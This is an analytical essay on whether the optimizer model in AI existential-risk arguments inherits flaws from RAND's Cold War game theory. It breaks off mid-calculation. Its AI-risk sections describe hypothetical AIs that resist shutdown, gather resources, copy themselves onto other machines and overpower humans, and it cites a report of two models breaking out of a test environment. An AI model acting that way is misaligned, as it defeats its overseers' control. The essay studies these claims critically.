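# Whether AI risk's optimizer model inherits the blind spots of Cold War rationality

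## The two bodies of thought being compared

Expected-utility theory is a mathematical account of how to choose when the results are uncertain. Mathematicians and economists gave it its modern form in the 1940s and 1950s, and American strategists of the period used it, together with game theory, to think about nuclear war. Half a century later, several writers on artificial intelligence used the same theory to describe a machine far more capable than any person, and to argue that it could end human civilization. Critics hold that this argument inherits the faults of the Cold War strategists' reasoning. Its defenders answer that the critics mistake a simplification for a forecast.

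### RAND and Cold War rationality

The RAND Corporation, an American research organization, began after the Second World War as a project inside the Douglas Aircraft Company to advise the US Air Force, and became an independent non-profit corporation in 1948. This comparison concerns two of its methods, systems analysis and game theory. Systems analysis compared whole military systems, many of them not yet built. The analyst fixed an objective, such as destroying a certain number of targets, listed the combinations of aircraft, bases and weapons that could achieve it, and worked out which cost least. Game theory, the mathematics of situations in which each party's result depends on what the others do, offered a way to reason about an opponent who was also reasoning. In its best-known example, the prisoner's dilemma, two prisoners decide separately whether to confess. Each gets a lighter sentence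 by confessing, whatever the other does, yet both fare worse if both confess than if both keep silent. Strategists saw the same structure in two states deciding whether to arm.

The phrase "Cold War rationality" comes from *How Reason Almost Lost Its Mind*, a book by six scholars (Erickson, Klein, Daston and colleagues, 2013). It refers to a campaign, running from about the end of the Second World War to the early 1980s, to settle what rationality should mean and how to use it. This rationality was optimizing, formal, algorithmic and mechanical, and its centres included RAND and the Cowles Commission, which worked on mathematical economics. In *The historical contingency of rationality*, a review of the book, the historian of science van Dongen (2014) describes a complete set of rules that would cover every possible situation and be the same for any person in any context. The ideal actor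 followed these rules, perhaps with the help of probability theory, to gain the most and lose the least. Such an actor resembles a machine processing code more than a person making a conscious judgment. The book's title refers to the moral and practical judgment that reason had once included and this rationality left out.

The work of Robert Freed Bales, a Harvard social scientist, shows how far the programme reached. Bales put three or four people in a room full of recording devices while observers sorted all of their interaction into twelve categories, from "Shows Solidarity" to "Shows Antagonism". He concluded that all small groups pass through the same phases of orientation, evaluation and control. The Air Force paid him to work at RAND on standardizing its information processing, and he believed that his scheme, if made abstract enough, also fitted the tasks of air defence: watching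 the skies, identifying hostile aircraft and managing the response.

The programme was less uniform than its critics sometimes suggest. According to Erickson and colleagues, its leading figures included Herman Kahn and Thomas Schelling, both theorists of nuclear strategy, but also Herbert Simon, who argued that real decision makers look for an option that is good enough, and Anatol Rapoport, a game theorist who turned against the nuclear strategists. It is also unclear how much of the policy came from the method. John von Neumann, the mathematician behind game theory, chaired an Air Force panel that recommended long-range nuclear missiles in 1954, and he received the Medal of Freedom two years later. The physicist Niels Bohr, who reasoned in a quite different style, urged openness about nuclear knowledge and lost his access to political leaders. Van Dongen suggests, only as a hypothesis,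 that the elites favoured the formal style partly because its early conclusions suited them, and notes that it later produced dissenting conclusions. If so, RAND's hawkish record is weaker evidence against the mathematics than it first appears.

### Expected utility and the theorem of 1944

An expected-utility maximizer is an agent that scores every outcome on one scale and takes the action with the highest probability-weighted score. The score of an outcome is its utility. For an action *a* with possible outcomes *o*, the quantity to maximize is

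EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

where P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of outcome *o* given action *a*, U(*o*) is the utility of that outcome, and Σ is an instruction to add up the products over all the outcomes.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's essay *On expected utility* discusses a choice between saving one life for certain and saving 1,000 lives with a probability of 1%. Suppose that utility equals the number of lives saved. The safe option then has an expected utility of 1, and the gamble has 0.01 × 1,000 = 10. An agent that maximizes expected utility therefore gambles, despite a 99% chance of saving nobody. Now suppose that the agent assigns a utility of only 50 to saving 1,000 people, and still assigns 1 to saving one person. The gamble's expected utility falls to 0.5, so the agent chooses the safe option. The formula is the same in both cases and does not determine which utility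 scale to use.

Utility can therefore differ from any physical quantity, including money. The classic illustration is a game that pays 2 coins with probability 1/2, 4 coins with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on without end. Each possible prize adds one coin to the average, so the expected payment is infinite, yet hardly anyone would pay much to play. In the eighteenth century, Daniel Bernoulli proposed measuring the value of money by its logarithm. *Utility and Rational Decision-Making* (Wahde, 2007) calculates that the game's expected utility is then about 0.602, the base-10 logarithm of 4. An agent with this utility function would therefore value the game the same as four coins.

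Bernoulli simply chose a scale. In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern started instead from preferences and derived the scale from them; the full proof followed in the second edition of 1947. Their theorem concerns an agent that chooses among gambles, and it assumes roughly four things:

- The agent can compare any two gambles.
- If it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
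- If B lies between A and C in its ranking, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Mixing the same third gamble into two options, in the same proportion, never reverses the agent's preference between them.

Given these conditions, there is a utility function that assigns higher numbers to preferred outcomes and values every gamble at the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities. The numbers come from the agent's choices. Suppose the best outcome has a utility of 1 and the worst has a utility of 0. If the agent is indifferent between a middling outcome for certain and a gamble with a 70% chance of the best outcome and a 30% chance of the worst, the middling outcome has a utility of 0.7. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are on a thermometer.

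The theorem shows that an agent's preferences meet the conditions if and only if it chooses like an expected-utility maximizer. Whether any real person, government or machine has such preferences is an empirical question. An agent that has them need not calculate anything, because the theorem concerns only the pattern of its choices. The conditions require only consistency, so an agent that consistently prefers more suffering to less could satisfy them.

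### The AI risk argument

The argument that advanced AI could destroy humanity comes in many versions. The one at issue here has four premises:

1. A sufficiently capable AI will act as if it were maximizing something.
2. Its aim will differ from human aims.
3. Most aims give an agent reason to gain resources and to avoid shutdown.
4. Where aims conflict, the more capable agent prevails.

A capable AI would therefore take resources that people need and defeat their attempts to stop it. Researchers in the field call an AI "misaligned" if it pursues aims its makers or users did not intend. Premise 1 contains the optimizer model, which describes a future AI as an expected-utility maximizer, or as something close enough to one that the same conclusions follow.

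The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave premise 1 its best-known defence in a lecture of March 2008. In the published transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he argues that an agent that departs from expected-utility maximization is open to exploitation. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and never end up better off. Markets and natural selection put pressure only on flaws that some competitor already exploits, whereas an AI able to rewrite itself would have an incentive to remove every flaw it could find, provided the repair didn't take too many resources. At its limit, that process produces the rational agent of economics. This coherence argument goes a step beyond the theorem. *AI prediction case study 5*, an assessment on the forum LessWrong, objects that the theorem does not directly imply that an AI will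 be driven to become a maximizer. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who otherwise sides with Omohundro, has a related doubt. He points out in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that an agent with incoherent beliefs loses little if it never expects to meet a clever bookmaker.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue for premise 1 differently. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that training itself produces AIs with persistent goals. The book's online supplement, *Resources for Chapter 3*, defines an AI as "wanting" something if it reliably steers towards certain outcomes, anticipating obstacles and adapting to change. The chess program Stockfish, which defends its pieces and sets traps, wants to win in this sense, whether or not it feels anything. This argument doesn't use the 1944 theorem, so a successful critique of utility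 theory would weaken Omohundro's case for premise 1 much more than theirs.

The usual starting point for premise 2 is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. On this view, a very clever machine need not be wise or kind, but the thesis alone gives no reason to expect a bad goal. Bostrom adds that a simple goal, such as calculating the decimals of pi, would probably be technically easier to build in than a concern for human welfare. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a bad goal is likely. Engineers do not write a modern AI's aims directly. They run an optimization process that adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs well, and the resulting aims may have little to do with the ones they intended. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution, which favoured humans who survived and reproduced but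 produced a species that craves ice cream. The journalist Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of their book, replies that evolution had no engineer to pause the process, test the results and make changes. This weakens the analogy, but it does not show how well the engineers' tests work.

Premise 3 also goes back to Omohundro, who illustrated it with a robot whose only goal is to play chess. Nobody tells the robot to protect itself, but it can't play chess while switched off, so by its own scoring almost any action that prevents this is better than one that allows it. More computing power would improve its chess, so it also has reason to break into other machines and copy itself onto them. Omohundro compared the robot to a human sociopath obsessed with chess, and restated the case at greater length in 2012. Bostrom gave the name "instrumental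 convergence thesis" to the general claim that agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same means. He listed self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology and more resources. Later researchers have tried to turn parts of the thesis into theorems about power-seeking.

Bostrom qualifies the thesis more carefully than many who repeat it. He says many intelligent agents are likely to pursue these means, but allows for exceptions. Gathering resources may not be worth the effort for an agent that lacks easy ways to acquire and use them, or for one that faces rivals of similar strength. His most dramatic conclusions concern a "singleton", a superintelligent agent with no serious opposition, so the strength of premise 3 depends partly on premise 4.

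Bostrom had written about that fourth premise earlier, in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), where he thought it quite possible that the first superintelligence would be "unrivalled", able to bring about almost any outcome and to defeat any attempt to stop it. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) combined this claim with the orthogonality and instrumental convergence theses. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a reconstruction of the book's central argument, lists the two theses and the machine's power to bring any resource on Earth under its control as separate premises. The argument's conclusion is that existential catastrophe is "a plausible default outcome" of an explosion in machine intelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares state flatly that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques, everyone will die. They liken a war against one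 to a cavalry regiment of 1825 facing a modern army. Kraus objects that intelligence is not the same thing as power, and that laboratories could tighten their security, use cheaper AIs to monitor the stronger ones, and rely on resistance from billions of people and perhaps billions of other AI agents. Expected-utility theory does not settle this dispute, which depends on computer security, the speed of scientific research and the balance of forces at the time.

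The standard illustration of the argument is the paperclip maximizer. Bostrom imagined a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It turns the Earth, and then growing regions of space, into paperclip factories. It has no malice toward people, but they are made of, and depend on, material it can use to make paperclips. Bostrom has said he does not expect this particular scenario to happen.

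In a later variant, the goal is to make just 32 paperclips. Bostrom argues that an expected-utility maximizer could still go on gathering resources without limit. After it makes the thirty-second paperclip, there is a small chance that it miscounted or that a clip is faulty, and another check would reduce that chance. If checking has no downside and the AI has nothing better to do, even a one-in-a-billion gain in the probability of success is a reason to check again, and then again. A person would have stopped long before, but the AI continues because its decision rule is to maximize expected utility, with no notion of "good enough".

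Both the authorship and the lesson of the example are disputed. *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, an entry on LessWrong, credits Yudkowsky with the first mention, on an internet mailing list. Many readers took the story to be about a machine that carries out a careless instruction too literally. According to the entry, Yudkowsky has since said he meant that people give the AI one goal and its internal processes settle on a different one, which looks arbitrary to humans. Better instructions would solve the problem on the first reading but not on the second, because there the machine never adopts the goal in the instructions.

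### The documented link

Omohundro named the sources of his rational agent model. In the abstract of *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007), he wrote that self-improvement leads systems to converge on an architecture that arises from von Neumann's work on microeconomics. His 2008 lecture traced the expected utility theorem to von Neumann and to extensions by Robert Aumann and others in the early 1960s. In 2012 he gave the full lineage, crediting von Neumann and Morgenstern for cases in which the probabilities are objective facts, and Leonard Savage (1954) and Francis Anscombe and Aumann (1963) for cases in which they are an agent's own degrees of belief.

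Omohundro also showed that any real machine must fall far short of the formula. The straightforward way to find the best action takes a number of steps proportional to *N* × *S*^*N* × *A*^*N*, where *N* is the number of moments at which the agent acts, *S* the number of things it might sense and *A* the number of things it might do. With ten of each, that is 10^21 steps. He accepted that real systems must approximate, and placed full rationality at the end of a series that begins with systems that take the same action whatever they sense.

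These citations prove that the optimizer model descends from Cold War rationality, but not that it inherited any faults along with the mathematics, which economists, statisticians and mainstream AI researchers also use every day. The theory's role has also changed. Cold War strategists held up the maximizer as an ideal for American decision makers and assumed that Soviet decision makers behaved like one. Van Dongen remarks that this assumption was dangerous because this style of rationality had little standing in the USSR. For Omohundro and Bostrom, the maximizer is what a machine might become, and they wrote to warn against it.

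Critics of the AI argument, including, in different ways, the political theorist S. M. Amadae and the political scientist Henry Farrell, make three objections. First, they say the optimizer model is too abstract because it leaves out institutions, physical limits and other agents that would change the conclusion. Second, they say its users rely on worst-case reasoning, treating what could go wrong with a powerful machine as what will go wrong. Third, they say its users equate intelligence with optimization and so overlook judgment, the capacity to decide well where no rule settles which considerations apply. Defenders reply that the maximizer is an idealization (a deliberately false description that keeps what matters) or a limiting case that real systems would approach as they grew more capable and consistent. They say it was never a forecast of what engineers will build.

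## What it would mean to inherit a blind spot

A blind spot is something that a model cannot represent, that its users do not check for, and that changes the conclusion. Someone who says that the AI risk argument inherits the blind spots of Cold War rationality could mean that the optimizer model descends from mathematics that the nuclear strategists used. They could also mean that the two ways of thinking are similar, since both describe a decision-maker by a utility function and both consider catastrophe. Or they could mean that both contain the same error, and that it undermines the AI argument's conclusion as it undermined the strategists'.

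Omohundro's citations show that AI risk's optimizer model descends from Cold War rationality, and it is easy to list ways the two are alike. But neither fact proves that they share an error, and only a shared error would be a reason to doubt the conclusion about AI risk.

### Origins as evidence

The "genetic fallacy" is judging a claim merely by where it came from. *Why the genetic fallacy is not a fallacy* (2021), a post on the American Philosophical Association's blog, gives the example of smoking bans. When Western countries considered them, the tobacco industry pointed out that Nazi Germany had restricted smoking first. This was a poor argument because the evidence that smoking is harmful doesn't depend on who first acted on it. Likewise, the 1944 theorem would be just as valid if the Air Force had never taken an interest in it.

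*When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?* (Klement 2002) explains that a belief's origin can still bear on whether it is true. If someone with good eyesight sees a cat on a mat a few feet away in daylight, the way the belief arose is a good reason to think it true. Discrediting a belief's origin, however, usually removes a reason to believe it without supplying a reason to disbelieve it. A toy that answers yes-or-no questions at random is unreliable, but it is right about half the time, so learning that a belief came from the toy does not show that the belief is false. To show that, a critic would need to trace the belief to a source that is wrong more often than right, and such sources are rare.

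Yudkowsky accepts that a belief's origins can be relevant to judging it. In *The Genetic Fallacy*, he observes that people trust a move recommended by the chess computer Deep Blue because they understand how its program searches, although they cannot check the search themselves. Critics can fairly ask what process led people to adopt the optimizer model, and whether that process would have favoured an accurate model over an inaccurate one.

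People may have adopted the model because they could solve it. Amadae makes a version of this point about game theory, which guarantees a single solution only in zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss. Many other games have several equilibria, or outcomes in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone, and the theory may not determine which one rational players will reach. An analyst who had to give a general a definite answer therefore had a motive to describe a situation as zero-sum, whether or not it was.

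A related suspicion is that the model suited its sponsors' problems. Amadae (2018) points out in *Computable Rationality, NUTS, and the Nuclear Leviathan* that the theory of two-player zero-sum games is mathematically equivalent to linear programming, a method for allocating limited resources that George Dantzig developed for military logistics. She doubts that economists, who were sceptical at first, would have accepted the theory without early military support. Van Dongen adds that people expected methods of this kind to work in a very wide range of situations, although the methods had extremely limited success as guides to action.

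If this history is right, the prestige of expected-utility theory is poor evidence that the theory describes any particular agent well. That matters to someone who accepts the optimizer model because economists use it, but much less to someone persuaded by Omohundro's argument about exploitation or Yudkowsky and Soares's argument about training, which have to be answered on their merits. The suspicion about solvability also needs adjusting before it applies to AI, because Omohundro's own step count shows that nobody could calculate what a perfect maximizer would do in a realistic setting. The model is convenient for AI theorists because they can reason about a maximizer without knowing how anyone would build it.

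### A test in three parts

An argument from resemblance is an argument by analogy. *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reports three requirements that the philosopher Mary Hesse set out in 1966 for a good argument of this kind. The two cases must share observable features. In the familiar case, those features must be causally connected to the feature that the argument extends to the other case. And the cases must not be known to differ in anything essential to that connection.

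The entry describes Hesse's requirements as too strict in places, but it shows why shared mathematics alone is not enough to support an argument by analogy. "Has the same colour as", said of swans, and "is congruent with", said of line segments, obey the same logical rules. But the fact that swans of the same colour often gather in groups gives no reason to think that congruent line segments do. Two theories that share the expected-utility formula could likewise have unrelated errors.

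Adapted to the charge against the AI risk argument, these requirements give a test with three parts:

1. The flaw misled the strategists. There must be some judgment they got wrong, and the flaw must have helped to cause it.
2. The AI argument has the feature that caused the error.
3. The AI argument's conclusion depends on that feature, so that removing it would defeat or seriously weaken the conclusion.

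Bales's belief that all small groups pass through the same phases may well have misled the Air Force, but no premise of the AI argument concerns small groups, so a charge based on his work fails the second part of the test. The story of the 32 paperclips, by contrast, depends on maximization, since a machine with a notion of "good enough" would stop checking. This doesn't show that the general argument depends on maximization as heavily. A charge that fails the test may still point to a real weakness in the AI argument, but that weakness would not be inherited from Cold War rationality.

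### What the critics attack

Amadae makes the broadest charge, that game theory removed the thinking subject from rational choice. People had once ranked calculation as the lowest kind of mental work, but the postwar theory made it the hallmark of rationality. She connects this with the standard definition of a mechanical procedure as one that has finitely many precise instructions, always gives the same result in a limited number of steps, can be completed by a person without a machine, and requires no understanding from whoever carries it out. Because no understanding is required, a computer can carry out the procedure as well as a clerk can. Under a theory that defines rationality this way, there is therefore no distinction in principle between human and machine choosers, and military planners could imagine a command network that would go on fighting a war with no conscious person in charge.

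Her main example of the damage is nuclear deterrence. Under the doctrine of mutual assured destruction, or MAD, each side reserves its weapons for retaliation. Game theorists noticed that once an attack has happened, retaliation serves no purpose, so a rational victim would not retaliate, and a rational attacker would know this. The philosopher Gregory Kavka illustrated the same difficulty with a thought experiment. A being with great powers of prediction offers a woman a million dollars if she forms the intention today to drink a toxin tomorrow that would make her ill for a day. She will be paid before the time comes to drink, so tomorrow she will have no reason to drink it. Because she knows this today, it seems that she cannot form the intention.

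According to Amadae, strategists concluded that a state's nuclear threat is credible only if the state prepares to fight and win a nuclear war at every level. She calls this policy NUTS, for Nuclear Utilization Targeting Selection, and says that it had prevailed in the United States by 1980. She thinks the paradox was an artefact of the theory, because both sides could destroy each other regardless of what the theory implied about their willingness to do it.

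Her own chapter gives reason to doubt that this example passes the first part of the test, although it looks like a strong candidate. She names Thomas Schelling, Robert Jervis and Steven Brams as experts who knew game theory well and still favoured keeping nuclear weapons only to deter nuclear attack. She also allows that domestic politics and the arms industry may have contributed to the policy, though she holds the theory at least equally responsible. If people who shared the mathematics disagreed about the policy, the mathematics alone cannot have determined it. The example fails the second part because none of the AI argument's four premises requires anyone to make a credible threat.

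She is not a sceptic about dangerous AI either. *What Would It Take to Actually Trust Each Other?* (2026), a podcast page from the Center for Humane Technology, introduces her as the director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. In the Center's accompanying article, *The World That Game Theory Built*, she argues that people mistake game theory for a discovery when it is an invention. She worries about an arms race in which the AI itself "is programmed to be a strategic rational actor". She therefore treats something close to the maximizer as a real danger.

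In a review for The Point, the literary scholar Leif Weatherby and the computer scientist Ben Recht (2024) criticize *On the Edge*, a book in which the election forecaster Nate Silver praises gamblers, investors and AI engineers as people who maximize expected value. They illustrate the idea with a bet on the 2016 US presidential election that pays $500 if Donald Trump wins and costs $100 if he loses. The Huffington Post gave Trump a 2% chance of winning, which makes the expected loss $88. Silver gave him 29%, which makes the expected profit $74. Weatherby and Recht object that this reasoning defends Silver's forecast as a guide to making money, which is different from predicting the result.

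They also object that Silver turns the theory of betting into advice about how to live, whereas the mathematicians Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti used bets to measure how strongly a person believes something. Their cautionary example is Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, who applied expected-value reasoning to everything from his relationships to Shakespeare and went to prison for fraud. They say little about AI. They deny Silver's claim of a scientific consensus that language models will become sentient and kill people, and they mention Yudkowsky in passing, but do not discuss whether a capable machine would be a maximizer.

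Henry Farrell's *AI has limits, even if many AI people can't see them* (2026) reviews Recht's book *The Irrational Decision* and draws from it a general criticism of rationalists, that their "one weird trick" is to recast complex problems in a form their tools can solve. Farrell grants that the trick sometimes works brilliantly. Engineers simplified chip design by building computer chips from standard cells, and an algorithm could then find good layouts that no person would have seen. This worked because a chip is sealed and fully controlled. But a town choosing between a playground and a fire station has no agreed scale for comparing them, so it has nothing definite to optimize. The computer scientist Daphne Koller, who made important advances in solving poker, later gave up game theory. She told Recht that when she had to simulate people in complex systems, treating their decisions as random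 got her 90% of the way.

Farrell directs this charge at a method and at enthusiasm for AI. He adds Recht's argument that the tasks people can measure cleanly are also the ones machines can master. He accuses AI rationalists of reasoning from ridiculous premises to ridiculous results, but he doesn't name any premise of the AI risk argument. His point about politics bears mainly on premise 4, since a machine that was bad at politics would have more trouble defeating people who resisted it. His point doesn't show that a capable machine would lack a stable aim.

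Other writers do address the maximizer premise, but they make little use of history. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) observes that researchers have traditionally assumed that advanced AI will act as if it were maximizing expected utility. It rejects expected utility theory as a standard of rationality, partly because a rational agent need not be able to rank every pair of options, which the first condition of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem requires. *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky*, an article in AI Frontiers, bases its argument on how engineers build current systems, whose gains in reasoning have come largely from imitating people. Neither argument depends on the premise's connection to RAND.

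### Machines, states and forecasters

Critics use the same vocabulary for three different targets, which causes much of the confusion. Some object to describing an AI as a maximizer, which is premise 1. Others object to describing governments as rational players in a race to build AI, or to the people who assign probabilities to disaster. A good objection to one of these may not apply to the others.

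RAND itself now publishes models of an AI race. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) imagine two identical countries trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can substitute for human cognition on most or all economic and military tasks. Each country chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that neglects safety. The first to build AGI receives a benefit *A*, and the other a smaller benefit *B*. If only one accelerates, the slower country still finishes first with probability *x*, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both bear a cost *c*, which represents misuse, loss of control over the AI, or war between great powers.

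Suppose that *A* is 100, *B* is 20, *x* is 0.3 and *c* is 10. The expected payoffs, with country 1's listed first, are then:

| | Country 2: baseline | Country 2: accelerated |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1: baseline** | 60, 60 | 34, 66 |
| **Country 1: accelerated** | 66, 34 | 50, 50 |

Each country does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, and they end up with 50 each when they could have had 60. This is the prisoner's dilemma. It arises whenever

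(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

The left-hand side, 16 here, is what a country expects to gain by accelerating alone, before subtracting the cost. If *c* rises from 10 to 30, a country that accelerates alone gets 46 instead of 60, so neither has a reason to move first. Mutual restraint then becomes stable. Mutual acceleration remains stable too, so the countries need a way to assure each other that they are holding back.

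The third part of the test is easy to apply to a model this explicit. Abraham and colleagues conclude that a country will want to accelerate if it believes its rival will. This follows from their assumption that one accelerating country is enough to bring about the full cost, so a second adds no danger. They list this assumption among the model's limitations, and changing it can reverse the conclusion. Suppose that *c* is 10 when one country accelerates and 30 when both do. A country facing an accelerating rival then gets 34 by holding back and only 30 by accelerating, so it should hold back.

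In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also written for RAND, Root (2026) cites the use of game theory in the early nuclear age as his precedent. In his simplest model, the economies of the United States and China would grow most if the two countries cooperated, but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Possible "wonder weapons" and pre-emptive strikes make the outcome worse. Cooperation becomes possible once he adds existential risks that accumulate over time.

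Writers on AI risk reason about governments this way too. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) suggests that rational leaders might accept a 10% chance of human extinction to avoid a 99% chance of losing a war. Whether an expected-utility maximizer would do so depends on how much worse it rates extinction than defeat. If building the weapons removes all risk of defeat, and refraining removes all risk of extinction, a leader should take the gamble only if extinction is less than 9.9 times as bad as defeat, and the formula doesn't determine how much worse extinction is.

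These models do not require the AI to be a maximizer. The AI is only part of the cost term, and a reader who thinks the paperclip story is absurd could give that term the same value by considering terrorists with engineered viruses. Disproving the models would not affect premise 1.

*Trump and the AI rational actor problem*, which the journalist Robert Wright published in his newsletter NonZero in July 2026, shows how different the two questions are. Wright coins the term "rational actorism" for a naive faith in the rationality of human beings, including political leaders. He imagines a non-state group using an AI agent to take down part of the American power grid. Hawks in Washington blame China, an unwise president retaliates, and the exchange escalates into war. Two influential people objected to this scenario. One thought it unlikely that anyone would wrongly blame China, and the other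 wrote that "we wouldn't jump to a conclusion". Wright thinks both were assuming a judicious American leader. He presents their replies, with some irony, as the data behind his theory of why foreign-policy elites worry too little.

Two replies are thin evidence about a whole profession, but Wright's point about leaders doesn't depend on them. It also makes the outlook worse, because erratic leaders can stumble into wars that the players in a game-theoretic model would avoid. Yet Wright doesn't dispute the paperclip story, and he sees an example of it in a recent incident in which two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment to complete their task. He rejects the rational-actor model for presidents but takes a version of it seriously for machines, which is consistent because the temperament of presidents is not evidence about software.

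Forecasters are the remaining group that might have inherited a blind spot. *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, describes the near future of AI in dated steps. Its author biographies mention that Eli Lifland ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative. The connection with RAND shows nothing by itself. The ranking is legitimate evidence from a forecast's origins, because a good record shows that the forecaster's method has worked. It is weaker evidence about human extinction, for which no one can have a record.

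Weatherby and Recht complain that a number can make the unknown feel known. Their complaint applies most directly to estimates of how likely the AI argument's conclusion is. But someone can accept the argument's four premises without making such an estimate, and a worthless estimate would not make any premise false.

### Advice and warning

Writers on AI risk offer the optimizer model as a warning, whereas RAND offered it as advice to its own side. The difference is only partial, because RAND also modelled the enemy. *Another Way*, a newsletter essay, recounts that in 1948 RAND asked a summer intern to write a utility function for the Soviet Union so that American planners could predict its actions.

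The intern was the economist Kenneth Arrow, and according to Amadae, the assignment helped inspire his 1951 impossibility theorem. The theorem shows that no method of combining individual rankings of three or more options into one collective ranking can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. A country may therefore have no single utility function, even if each of its citizens has one. RAND's description of an opponent had this problem, and premise 1 also describes an opponent. A single AI system doesn't necessarily have the same problem, but the change from advice to warning doesn't prevent errors of this kind.

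The moral objection doesn't apply if the optimizer model is a warning rather than advice. Amadae condemns a form of rationality that gives life no intrinsic value and has no concern for whether civilization survives. That is a serious criticism of advice to a president, but not of a description of a paperclip maximizer, because those traits are what make the machine dangerous. If Bankman-Fried's career supports either side, it also supports the warning, since he tried to live by the formula and did a great deal of harm.

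The criticism that these models neglect judgment also changes when applied to AI risk. A method for advising people gives bad advice if it leaves out judgment, but a machine can be dangerous without deciding wisely, as long as it achieves its aims. A critic would therefore have to show that a machine without judgment would be ineffective as well as unwise.

Another criticism, that people who expect ruthless opponents help to create them, survives in an altered form. Telling governments that the first superintelligence will be unrivalled gives them reasons both to stay away from it and to build it first. In Abraham and colleagues' terms, the warning raises both the shared cost *c* and the prize *A*. Suppose it triples the cost in the example above, from 10 to 30, and doubles the prize, from 100 to 200. The expected gain from accelerating alone rises from 16 to 36, which still exceeds the cost,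 so both countries keep racing.

The distinction between advice and warning no longer holds when writers on AI risk recommend policies. Someone who tells a government to give up a valuable technology because even a small probability of extinction outweighs the benefits is using expected utility to advise their own side. The objections to RAND's advice then apply in full, including that the answer depends on numbers nobody knows how to choose.

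## Abstraction: what the models leave out

Abstraction means leaving features out of a description, while idealization means putting something false into it. A railway timetable that doesn't mention the trains' colour is abstract, but everything in it can be true. A physics exercise that assumes a frictionless track is idealized, because every real track has some friction. Critics who call the optimizer model too abstract are objecting to what it omits, so a defender can answer them by showing that the missing features would not change the conclusion.

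An omission can lead someone to a false conclusion. If a timetable doesn't list engineering works, a traveller who infers from it that the 9:15 will run on Sunday is assuming that there are none, and may be wrong.

An analyst can test whether an omission is harmless by putting the missing feature back, varying it across its realistic range, and seeing whether the conclusion changes. The result depends on which conclusion is being tested. A train's colour doesn't affect when it arrives, but it matters to someone who has agreed to meet a friend on the red train.

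### RAND's study of bomber bases

RAND's study of where to base American bombers was highly abstract, and it exposed a danger neglected in the existing plan. According to a later account by RAND, the work began in the summer of 1951 in response to questions from the Air Staff, the Air Force's headquarters. RAND finished the first phase in 1953 and briefed it widely within the Air Force. In the full report, *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases*, Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues (1954) asked which system of bases would give the bombing force of 1956 to 1961 the most striking power.

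The analysis started from a plan the Air Force had already drawn up. Its core was a fleet of about 1,600 B-47 medium bombers and their reconnaissance versions, which could fly 1,750 nautical miles to a target and return. In peacetime most of the force would stay at 30 bases in the United States, between 3,300 and more than 6,000 nautical miles from the Soviet industrial heartland. When war began, nearly all the combat-ready medium bombers would move to a network of about 70 bases overseas. Roughly half were operating bases, from which the bombers would fly their missions, and the rest were staging bases for stops along the way.

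Wohlstetter and his co-authors reduced a base largely to four distances: to the targets, to good entry points into the enemy's defences, to its source of supplies, and to the places from which the enemy could attack it. They paid less attention to local conditions such as weather and terrain, although these could make a base in the Arctic five or more times as expensive to build as a similar one elsewhere. They concluded that the Arctic's advantages for reaching northern Russia did not make up for the extra costs.

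They then compared four broad ways of using bases in wartime:

- bombers operate from advanced bases overseas, close to the Soviet Union;
- bombers operate from overseas bases further back;
- bombers operate from the United States and refuel in the air;
- bombers operate from the United States and land overseas only to refuel.

Improving one of the four distances can worsen another. A base close to Soviet targets shortens the American bombers' flight, but it is also easier for Soviet bombers to reach. Wohlstetter and colleagues concluded that under the original plan, most of the force would probably be seriously damaged on the ground. Refuelling in the air would keep the bombers further from danger, but it would cost so much that total striking power would fall drastically. They recommended refuelling on the ground overseas, because each bomber would then spend only a small fraction of its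 time at an exposed base. This system could destroy more than any of the others and offered the most choice of targets and routes.

The officers behind the original plan had assigned fighters and anti-aircraft guns to defend the overseas bases, though they gave relatively little emphasis to passive defence such as shelters and dispersal. The Air Staff had asked RAND for help, and by 1954 the Air Force had already adopted refuelling bases for some of its medium bombers. RAND's briefings may have contributed to that change. Even so, RAND had found a serious weakness in a plan made by experienced officers, using a method that left out most of what a base commander would know about a base. The case against the optimizer model therefore can't be that abstraction always misleads.

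The study also left out how likely a war was. Wohlstetter and his co-authors assumed a nuclear war in which the enemy attacks the bombers' bases, and compared how the systems would perform in it. Leaving out the probability of war doesn't affect a choice between bases that matter only if war comes. But the probability that the enemy would manage to strike the bases once war had begun can reverse the ranking.

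Suppose that the overseas operating system could destroy 100 targets if its bases escaped attack and 30 if they did not, while the refuelling system could destroy 90 and 70. These numbers are invented. If *p* is the probability that the enemy strikes the bases, the expected numbers of targets destroyed are

overseas operating: 100 − 70*p*

refuelling: 90 − 20*p*

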